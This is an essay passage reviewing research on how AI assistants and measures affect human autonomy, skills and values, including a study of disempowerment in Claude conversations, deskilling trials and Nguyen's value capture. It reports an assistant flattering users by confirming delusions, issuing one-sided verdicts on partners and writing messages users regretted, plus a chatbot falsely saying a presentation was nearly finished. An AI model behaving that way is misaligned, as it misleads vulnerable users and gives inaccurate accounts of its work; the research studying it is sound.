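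This definition measures something closer to autonomy than to agency, because it counts someone as disempowered even if she acts very effectively on values that another person has pressed on her. It also concerns what happens to people rather than what they are capable of, since the woman who sent the wrong comment could still have written her own.

Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could disempower the user. They compare this to a medical consultation, where the potential always exists because the doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness, whether or not the doctor abuses that control. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user saying that she had acted on a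 false belief or regretted following the assistant's advice.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of potential. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is a mild case of reality distortion potential, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is a severe one. A user who says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance is a severe case for value judgements.

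### What the conversations contained

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | none found |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 |

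Severe potential to distort beliefs was more common than severe potential to distort value judgements or actions, but all three occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the rate found for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Rates were also higher among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

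On questions of belief, the assistant more often agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected than invented facts, which it rarely did. For example, it replied "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking him. On value judgements, it judged people from the user's account alone, calling a partner toxic or narcissistic and telling the user to leave. On decisions about what to do, it wrote complete scripts, including romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users apparently sent many of these word for word. Some later told the assistant that they had regretted it at once and that "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, though some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

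Users nearly always asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back. The scripted messages therefore look like reliance, since the assistant wrote what users asked for. Its confirmation of false beliefs is more suspicious. A user who asks "am I crazy?" is inviting an honest answer, and an assistant that keeps confirming the user's fears behaves as one would expect of a system that learned from people's approval.

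### How accurate are these figures?

Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation mild would fail only on the severe cases. Severe cases are so rare that even a few errors matter. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the figure for beliefs. The first screening lowered the rates, because it missed a little over a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as precise.

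The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so a man who regrets a message a week later and never mentions it to Claude is not counted. They therefore think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low, which is likely if the classifier rarely flags regret or delusion where there is none. Finding no distorted value judgements is weak evidence that there were none, because a person who has adopted someone else's values has no particular reason to complain.

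All the data came from one company's product, and other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Most importantly, the study has no comparison group, so the transcripts can't show what effect the assistant had. Without the assistant, somebody who believes his neighbours are spying on him might have found just as much encouragement on an internet forum, or might have dropped the idea.

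### Did the problem grow during 2025?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common in the summer, then less common towards the end of the period.

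Neither the release of new models nor a change in subject matter fully explains the sharp increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before it, but the rise continued over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Users also talked more about risky subjects as the year went on, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

Improved models could also explain the trend. Suppose that 100 rated conversations include 60 complaints about failed tasks and two conversations with a worrying degree of deference. If a better model prevents 40 of the failures and those users then leave no rating, the same two conversations rise from 2% to 3.3% of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause, and could not do so from their data.

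### Do ratings reward disempowerment?

The ratings provide the strongest link to a fixed objective. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation in all three forms. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief also gave better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average only where people had acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs, cases the researchers had often recognised by the users' regret. Ratings were therefore a warning sign only when people knew that something had gone wrong.

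A company that trained an assistant on these ratings would risk rewarding it for misleading people. The comparison is imperfect, because people who want to talk about a relationship may give higher ratings than people whose code has just failed, although the researchers found the same pattern across topics. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

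Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They used Opus to generate 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the assistant to take over, for example by asking it to confirm a claim or decide what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a bad answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best answer from increasingly large sets of these. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering answers among those chosen stayed roughly level, which suggests that the model neither favoured nor penalised them.

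This is the only result in the section that shows what happens when optimisation gets stronger, and it doesn't show the damage that the fixed-objective argument predicts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that a machine can always raise its score by giving up something the score omits. Here the score apparently omitted the user's autonomy, but taking it away didn't raise the score. But choosing the best of 32 answers is much weaker optimisation than full training, and Sonnet 4.5 had already been trained, so any effect of that training was present from the start. The model that graded the answers also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them.

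A preference model that neither rewards nor penalises disempowerment does nothing to prevent it. The researchers propose training preference models to account for people's empowerment. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) instead proposes teaching users to recognise the assistant's failures, but his only evidence is informal observations from his own courses.

### Losing a skill

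Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the person needed that skill to perceive the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS instead is not disempowered, because she can still see where she is and go where she wants. But Russell's worry about enfeeblement is that people will lose skills and independence to machines that serve them well, so that worry needs separate evidence.

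The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now highlight suspicious areas on their screens. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

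The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived. Afterwards, when they examined patients without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

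The study did not randomly assign patients or doctors to the two periods. The patients seen without AI after its introduction may have differed from those seen before, or the season may have affected the results. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since taken up the question in a prospective trial, with measurements planned in advance.

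If the effect is real, it is a case of reliance, in which the doctors became less able to act without the software. That would matter most in a hospital where the software was sometimes unavailable. The software was meant to find growths, and nothing in the study suggests that it served any other purpose. Making it better at finding them might even have made the doctors less attentive.

### Learning with an assistant

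The doctors already had their skill, but pupils and trainees may never acquire one if a machine does the exercises for them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, some of whom could use a basic GPT-4 tutor while practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which brings together research on the subject, reports that, compared with students who had no AI, those with access to the tutor scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Because the trial assigned access at random, it provides much stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study.

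The students' practice scores rose while their learning fell, so the scores stopped being a good proxy for learning. But the students were the ones trying to get the problems done, and the tutor gave them what they asked for. This is the in-between case of the homework assistant, where the software's objective didn't malfunction but a different one would probably have helped.

Whether people do the work themselves seems to matter more than whether AI is involved. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 84th percentile.

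Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant able to write the complete solution. All had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. They finished the coding task in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for those without the assistant, but that difference could easily be chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people also need to check a machine's work. Those without the assistant had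 run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them this skill.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
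| Had it repeatedly check and repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those with no AI and were nearly as fast as those who let it do everything. But the groups were tiny. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

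In the study's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In another, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. These were paid crowd workers with an interest in finishing quickly, so they may have been able to manage without it. Still, their behaviour shows how hard it may be to preserve a skill simply by asking people to practise.

Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if only one has learned anything. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and linked their records to prestigious competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns are consistent with those competitions admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead. They don't prove that AI caused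 the difference, but they suggest why an employer who sees only assisted work might not notice that a trainee has stopped learning.

### Accepting an answer without checking it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish what they call cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. Using a calculator to work out a percentage is offloading, because the person saves mental effort but still decides which percentage to work out and what to do with it. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts a machine's answer as her own with little scrutiny.

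The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using reasoning questions designed so that the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly.

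Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were paid for correct answers and given feedback after each answer. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed effortful thinking less, were more likely to go along with the chatbot.

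The 15-point drop when the chatbot is wrong has to be weighed against the 25-point gain when it is right. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the average effect is 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people who behaved like these participants would gain 21 points on average. Accepting its answers could therefore be sensible for someone who wants to get puzzles right, though perhaps not for someone who needs to know which of her answers are wrong.

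The experiment shows that people would often fail to catch errors that came from a bad objective. It isn't evidence that the chatbot's own objective was bad, because the researchers planted the errors. The experiment also bears on autonomy, because a person who adopts even a correct answer without thinking has no reasons of her own for it. This hardly matters when the question is the price of a ball, but it matters more when she asks whether her husband loves her.

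*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to mathematics. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time people spent on problems and the knowledge they retained, and that the effect varied with age and supervision. The paper argues that calculators and spreadsheets caused no similar decline because they left the reasoning to the student. Surrender is a plausible explanation, but study time and later knowledge are only indirect evidence of what a student was thinking when she accepted an answer.

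### People who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day say it has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded video diaries and then spent about two hours with an interviewer at home or at work. Google's Jigsaw unit helped design the study and co-funded it with another part of Google.

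People most often reported a greater ability to shape their lives. Koh, the parent of an autistic child, had learned enough from AI to judge whether clinicians knew what they were doing, and no longer felt out of control. Lotte, a flight attendant in her mid-forties, used it to start making music. Others felt it helped them think clearly, understand their emotions or deal with colleagues.

These gains mattered more to them than errors did. Rhonda, who ran a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to do it herself. She kept using the chatbot, partly because she believed AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people like her care less about whether the machine is trustworthy than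 whether they feel more capable with it.

The participants were aware of the risks. Travis, who enjoyed the help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Lila repeatedly got stuck revising emails with AI because she assumed whatever it wrote was better than her own version. Some confident people with settled lives, such as a young man in Singapore's semiconductor industry, felt no change in their agency.

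These are the perceptions of people who had already chosen to use AI every day, so they cannot show how common such gains are, or how many people tried AI and gave up. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may not last. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI allowed consultants without technical training to do data science, but they could no longer do it once they lost access. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton. It still increases what a person can do, provided that she can keep using it.

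Similar evidence comes from *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026), which asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Nearly 37% described work they previously couldn't do, and 45% described doing familiar work faster. These are also self-reports, and they come from employees of a company that sells AI assistants, but they count against any general claim that relying on a machine reduces a person's options. A developer may learn less about each tool and still have more projects to choose from.

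The people who reported the largest gains tended to have unstable lives and little support. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and was estranged from friends and family. She called her chatbot her adviser and big sister, and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In the Claude data, vulnerability, dependence on the assistant and emotional attachment to it were each associated with higher rates of both potential and actual disempowerment. If a chatbot told Angela to leave her partner, Sharma and colleagues' classifier might well have flagged the conversation. Whether she gained or lost autonomy depends on what her partner was like and what she wanted, and a transcript may not show either.

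People who gained more control over their own lives rarely felt they could influence anything larger. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Berlin, felt powerless about what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. "It's just going to happen."

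## Can a fixed measure replace what people value?

A feed that shifts people's preferences gains clicks by doing so. People's values can also narrow when no system stands to gain, because a number is easier to live by than the thing it stands for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a relative who took a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. They had a score for walking but none for the opera, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

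In his definition, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning in the part of life it covers, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances.

### How a ranking changed what law students wanted

Nguyen's main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools concentrated on academic research, some on corporate practice, and others on helping their local communities. To choose between them, an applicant had to ask what she wanted from a career in law.

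Once the rankings appeared, most applicants assumed that they should go to the "best" school and used the list to decide which school that was. The formula gave most weight to the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that focused on serving a poor neighbourhood therefore fell in the rankings and soon lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

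The schools could have behaved this way without any change in values. An administrator could care as much as ever about the neighbourhood and still chase the ranking to keep the school open, which is an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. Nguyen thinks the applicants were captured, because most of them seemed to care about the rank itself. This is harder to establish than he suggests. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants, and someone who writes that she must get into a top school may want the rank itself or the job it would help her get. A better test would be to ask which school she would choose if no employer saw the list.

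The United Nations' Human Development Index comes closer to such a test. Its committee published the country ranking with a long report explaining how crude it was. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to climb the ranking, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. (They may have wanted the prestige.)

A person can use a ranking without being captured by it. Suppose an applicant wants to work on immigration reform. She knows that a famous school would give her influence, so she consults the list, but she turns down the school in 8th place for the one in 20th because it has better training in immigration law. If she instead chose the 8th just because it ranks higher, the ranking would have captured her. She might still sincerely say that she cares most about immigrants while judging every school, internship and job by its position on some list, so an interviewer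 who asked about her values would not detect the capture. Nguyen calls this application capture and suspects that it is as common as a wholesale change of values.

### Why capture needs no manipulator

According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told Nguyen to care about the rankings of philosophy journals, but everyone around him talked in terms of rankings, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. His work bored him so much that he nearly left the profession after ten years.

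Value capture can happen without a manipulator, meaning a person or optimiser whose results improve when the victim changes. It needs only a measure and a person with a reason to adopt it. Many people buy a Fitbit because they hope it will change what motivates them, and Nguyen counts these willing cases as capture too. He suggests that people tend to trust whatever is easy to take in, and nearly everyone finds numbers easy. People can also use a number to settle hard questions about what to do next, and a number is easier to defend to strangers than a personal taste.

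It is therefore unclear whether a captured person has lost autonomy, and Nguyen is undecided. He tried an argument from autonomy in an earlier draft but dropped it, partly because everyone first gets their values from parents, friends and teachers. In the published version, he argues that people do better with values they have adjusted to fit themselves. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people try out a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them engaged or bored, and revise it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then aimed to climb elegantly, and came home happy and rested.

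Someone wearing a Fitbit can't make the same kind of adjustment, since they can't change what the device counts. Nguyen thinks a better metric wouldn't solve this, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere and so can't let each person alter them.

This shows that people lose something through value capture, but not that it leaves them worse off overall. A man who hated exercise and now walks for an hour a day to meet a target on his fitness wristband may be healthier than he would have been after years of searching for a sport he loved. Nguyen accepts that such trades can be worth making, but he objects that people see the benefit clearly and hardly notice the loss.

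The harm is greater when a machine optimises the same measure, because someone who has come to value only that measure is less likely to notice what it leaves out. If a feed maximises likes and its user has come to want likes above all, she'll see the feed's success as her own.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores that free people in games stifle them at work. A Publishers Weekly review, also titled *The Score*, summarises his view that scoring in games creates conditions for solving problems creatively, whereas in institutions it leads to rigid policies and distorted values. In *Value Capture*, he describes a game's goal as a temporary refuge from the complexity of real values. A chess player stops wanting to trap her opponent's king when the game ends, but a journal ranking has no such end point. Martin (2026), who writes about board games, objects in *Book Review* that Nguyen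 frequently conflates games with other things. The contrast does depend on how easily people can stop, and a professional footballer can't walk away from the score as an amateur can.

### When the goal itself misleads

Nguyen worries about simplified values. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley make a separate criticism, which applies even when a measure describes the goal perfectly. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argue that the intermediate steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance to the goal discards them. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap. To get them out, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

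They tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that scored best. In one version, a robot scored more the closer it was to the goal when its time ran out. In another, called novelty search, the score ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for ending up somewhere new:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₅) / 15

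Here d₁ to d₁₅ are the squared distances from the robot's final position to the 15 nearest final positions of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier robots. A robot scored higher if it stopped where few others had. A third version assigned scores at random. The rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

| Maze | Successful runs, rewarding closeness to the goal | Successful runs, rewarding novelty | Successful runs, random scores |
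|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Robots stuck in a dead end therefore scored better than robots starting along the real route, and the goal-driven algorithm kept copying the stuck ones. Novelty search soon ran out of new places inside the dead ends, so it moved on to other parts of the maze. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but the goal-driven one needed about three times as many attempts.

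Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance. Walking requires a rhythmic leg movement, which usually makes the robot fall over at first. Rewarding distance penalises these falls, so the search discards the rhythm before it can develop into walking.

In workshop slides, Stanley gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One line of pictures led to a skull. When researchers made that skull the target, the typical results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. A more accurate way of comparing pictures would have made the results worse, because the skull's ancestors didn't look like skulls and people had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons. Stanley concludes that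 the stepping stones to a final product "almost never" resemble it, and *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its guidance.

### From mazes to lives and institutions

"Almost never" goes beyond what the mazes show. Lehman and Stanley designed them with misleading dead ends, and in the medium maze, simply rewarding closeness to the goal worked every time. The experiment proves that an accurate measure of closeness to a goal can be no better a guide than chance, but it can't show how many careers, research programmes or schools resemble the hard maze.

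The experiment also differs from a human life. Each run allowed up to 250,000 attempts, and failure had no consequences for the robot. A person can try perhaps five careers, and is older after each. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could find endless new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than the goal-driven method. Someone who pursued novelty for its own sake might likewise collect half-finished degrees. An institution that funds hundreds of projects is closer to the experiment because it can absorb many failures and keep the unexpected successes, so it has better reason than a single student to reserve some of its money for work that doesn't look like progress.

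Novelty search also relied on measurement. It scored robots with a fixed formula, and the researchers chose to compare final positions because they knew the task was to reach a particular place. When they compared robots only by distance from the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could look identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. They still had to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, and suggest using an objective to refine what it finds.

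### Does AI assistance make people's work more alike?

If good work can come from unpromising beginnings, a society benefits when people have different starting points. AI assistants could reduce that variety even while helping each user.

The best-known early evidence comes from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. The usefulness ratings included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test.

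The researchers also turned each story into a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These changes are small, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI but readers get a narrower choice, a loss nobody could detect from a single story. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* adds that writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more.

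The writers were not rewarded for good work, and they could only ask the AI for ideas, not discuss or revise them with it. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, removed both limits. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant freely. The researchers paid bonuses either for technical quality or for originality compared with other participants.

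Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91% in the story trial). The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". People rarely submitted them unchanged, and their final texts were much more varied, though on most measures still more alike than texts by people working alone. Rewarding originality increased variety among AI users, clearly for the pitches, but the increase for the stories was not statistically significant. Participants rewarded for originality still used the assistant but copied less of its text. More experienced AI users tended to rely more on its suggestions and produced more similar work, which suggests that practice alone won't solve the problem.

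It also seems to matter which part of the work people hand over. In a preregistered experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that variety fell mostly where AI supplied the ideas. Groups of writers from different language backgrounds kept their advantage in variety if they kept generating ideas themselves. Jo and Raghavan's story writers planned their stories without AI, which should have protected them, but any full draft they requested may have replaced the plan. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, in which language models preserved the core content but made the writing simpler and more uniform. That is roughly what one would expect if people mostly use their own ideas and let AI polish the sentences.

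Training on human ratings may be part of the cause. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike and reduced the variety of words and content. An assistant that learned what raters prefer on average could well push everyone towards that average, though this is only one experiment with an old model.

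None of these studies shows value capture. Two people can write similar stories and care about different things, and someone who accepts a dull opening line may just want to finish. Capture would occur if writers came to judge their stories by how closely they matched what the assistant produces. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same writers for months and ask them to choose between drafts without telling them which came from AI. The experiments also cover only writing, so they provide little evidence about whether AI narrows larger choices, such as what people study or where they live.

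### What measures make possible

Jo and Raghavan's bonus for originality was itself a measure, and it helped. Measures also have other uses that personal reflection could not replace.

Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile river valley than in poor country. A king who gave each soldier one hide would have treated them more equally than one who gave each of them ten acres, since some of the acres would have been barren. But while anyone with a measuring chain could check an acre, only local people could say how large a hide was in a particular place. A clerk in the capital could not have checked whether an official had given his cousin a generous hide.

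The acre is better for accountability because it leaves so much out. The same is true of school grades. A fair comparison between people who have never met usually requires a measure that fits none of them perfectly. A student learns more about her essay from a written report than from a B, but an admissions officer can't use the report to compare her with 5,000 other applicants. Without a common scale, he may fall back on the names of schools he knows.

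When people coordinate around a shared measure, it can leave out part of what they value, even if they chose it themselves. Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. He wanted it to demand creative work and a variety of intellectual interests, but the group needed targets that a changing set of representatives could track for years. In his slightly fictionalised account, they settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour, which left out part of what members cared about. Nguyen thinks the loss is worth accepting for aims such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, where millions of people have to act together. He sees much less to gain from a shared standard for music or family life. He draws an analogy with federal government and recommends "value federalism", in which people hold some values in common at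 the largest scale and settle others locally or alone.

### When a measure serves without taking over

A measure serves a person's values only if she can explain its purpose without referring to the measure itself, and sometimes checks whether it serves that purpose. Nguyen imagines using a Fitbit for a few months and then asking whether his body feels better and whether he is happier. If not, he drops it or adds other goals. The check has to use something the device doesn't record, because a higher step count can't show whether the extra steps have helped him. Overruling the measure at least once, as John and Shelley could have done by going to the opera, is a good sign that a person is still in charge.

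People can overrule a measure only if they can bear the consequences. Someone can simply stop wearing a fitness wristband, but a law school that ignores the rankings loses donors and applicants, even if its staff remember its mission clearly. In such cases, the people who publish the measure have to revise it, or those who rely on it have to consult something else as well. People chose the formula and can change it, but this requires someone with the authority to do so and a reason to listen to those it serves badly.

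An AI system that optimises the measure makes both requirements harder to meet. It may reach extreme scores before the next check is due, and if it runs a service that people can't leave, they can no longer overrule it themselves. The woman with the scheduling assistant can protect her free time as long as she still misses it and can switch the assistant off.

Nguyen stopped following the journal rankings and followed his curiosity instead, which seemed at the time likely to end his career. He doesn't claim that others can easily do the same. Near the end of *The Score*, in a passage that Martin quotes, he says of stopping, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

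## Would people keep a purpose if machines did everything well?

Nguyen still had philosophy to write after he gave up on the journal rankings. Russell worries about enfeeblement, in which people lose skill, independence and drive by relying on machines. These people would have no work like Nguyen's to return to, because machines would do all of it better than they could.

### A trillion years of learning

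In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings. That is roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. His argument runs like this:

1. Each generation has to learn its skills from the last, at great cost in time and effort.
2. People accept that cost, and reward one another for it, mainly because things would fall apart if they didn't.
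3. Machines that did everything well would take that reason away.
4. Without it, learning may decay very rapidly, unless people take steps to prevent this.
5. People who have stopped learning have little autonomy and little purposeful activity.

Russell supports step 1 with the example of children raised by wolves, who have some survival skills but no language, let alone an interest in physics. He infers that scientific curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture. For step 2, he lists the grades, honours and Nobel Prizes that reward learning. He thinks these exist mostly because they are useful, rather than because of the Enlightenment, in which case they may not outlast their usefulness.

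Steps 2 and 4 are the weak ones, and the history of old skills is a partial test of them. Medieval English kings ordered men to practise with the longbow. Once guns removed the need, archery survived as a sport for a small minority. Much the same happened to hand weaving. A country loses little by having few archers, but it would lose a great deal if only a few people could follow an argument or judge a machine's advice. The interview's host similarly asks how children who never expect to need a job would become informed enough to know what they want from the machines.

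This decline can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose learning a skill takes 10 units of effort, the need for it adds 8 units of benefit, and people's enjoyment of it is spread evenly from 0 to 12. Everyone whose enjoyment is above 2 will learn it, which is 83% of people. Once a machine removes the need, only those above 10 will learn it, or 17%. If the culture then adds honours worth 4, the share rises to 50%. Russell's "steps" would have to work roughly this way, by making learning more attractive for reasons other than need.

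The argument depends on machines being very capable, but not on their having the wrong objective. A person may hand over her tax return, then her cooking, then her children's homework, and be right each time in thinking that the machine will do it better.

The two claims overlap if people also want to remain capable in the long run. A machine's objective is then incomplete if it omits this preference, and Russell replies that a good machine would hold back some of its help. That could preserve people's skills but not restore the need for them, because a person left to tie her own shoelaces knows that the machine could have tied them.

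### Forster's underground rooms

Russell uses "The Machine Stops" to describe where this could end. In Forster's story, people live alone in underground rooms where the Machine brings them food, baths and music at the press of a button. Vashti knows several thousand people through her screen and gives short lectures on the history of music. Her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the earth, which she finds distasteful. As the Machine gradually breaks down, people complain about the faults, then get used to them. Nobody understands the whole Machine well enough to repair it, and the people underground die when it stops.

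The ending of "The Machine Stops" warns about dependence on a machine that can fail, and a more reliable machine would avoid that collapse. But Russell already calls life before the breakdown a disaster, when people can think of nothing more useful to do than listen to lectures. The story is an imperfect example of a machine that does everything well, though, because some of what repels the reader is tyranny. Under the Machine's rules, infants who seem likely to grow up too strong are killed, and Kuno risks expulsion to the surface, where people expect him to die.

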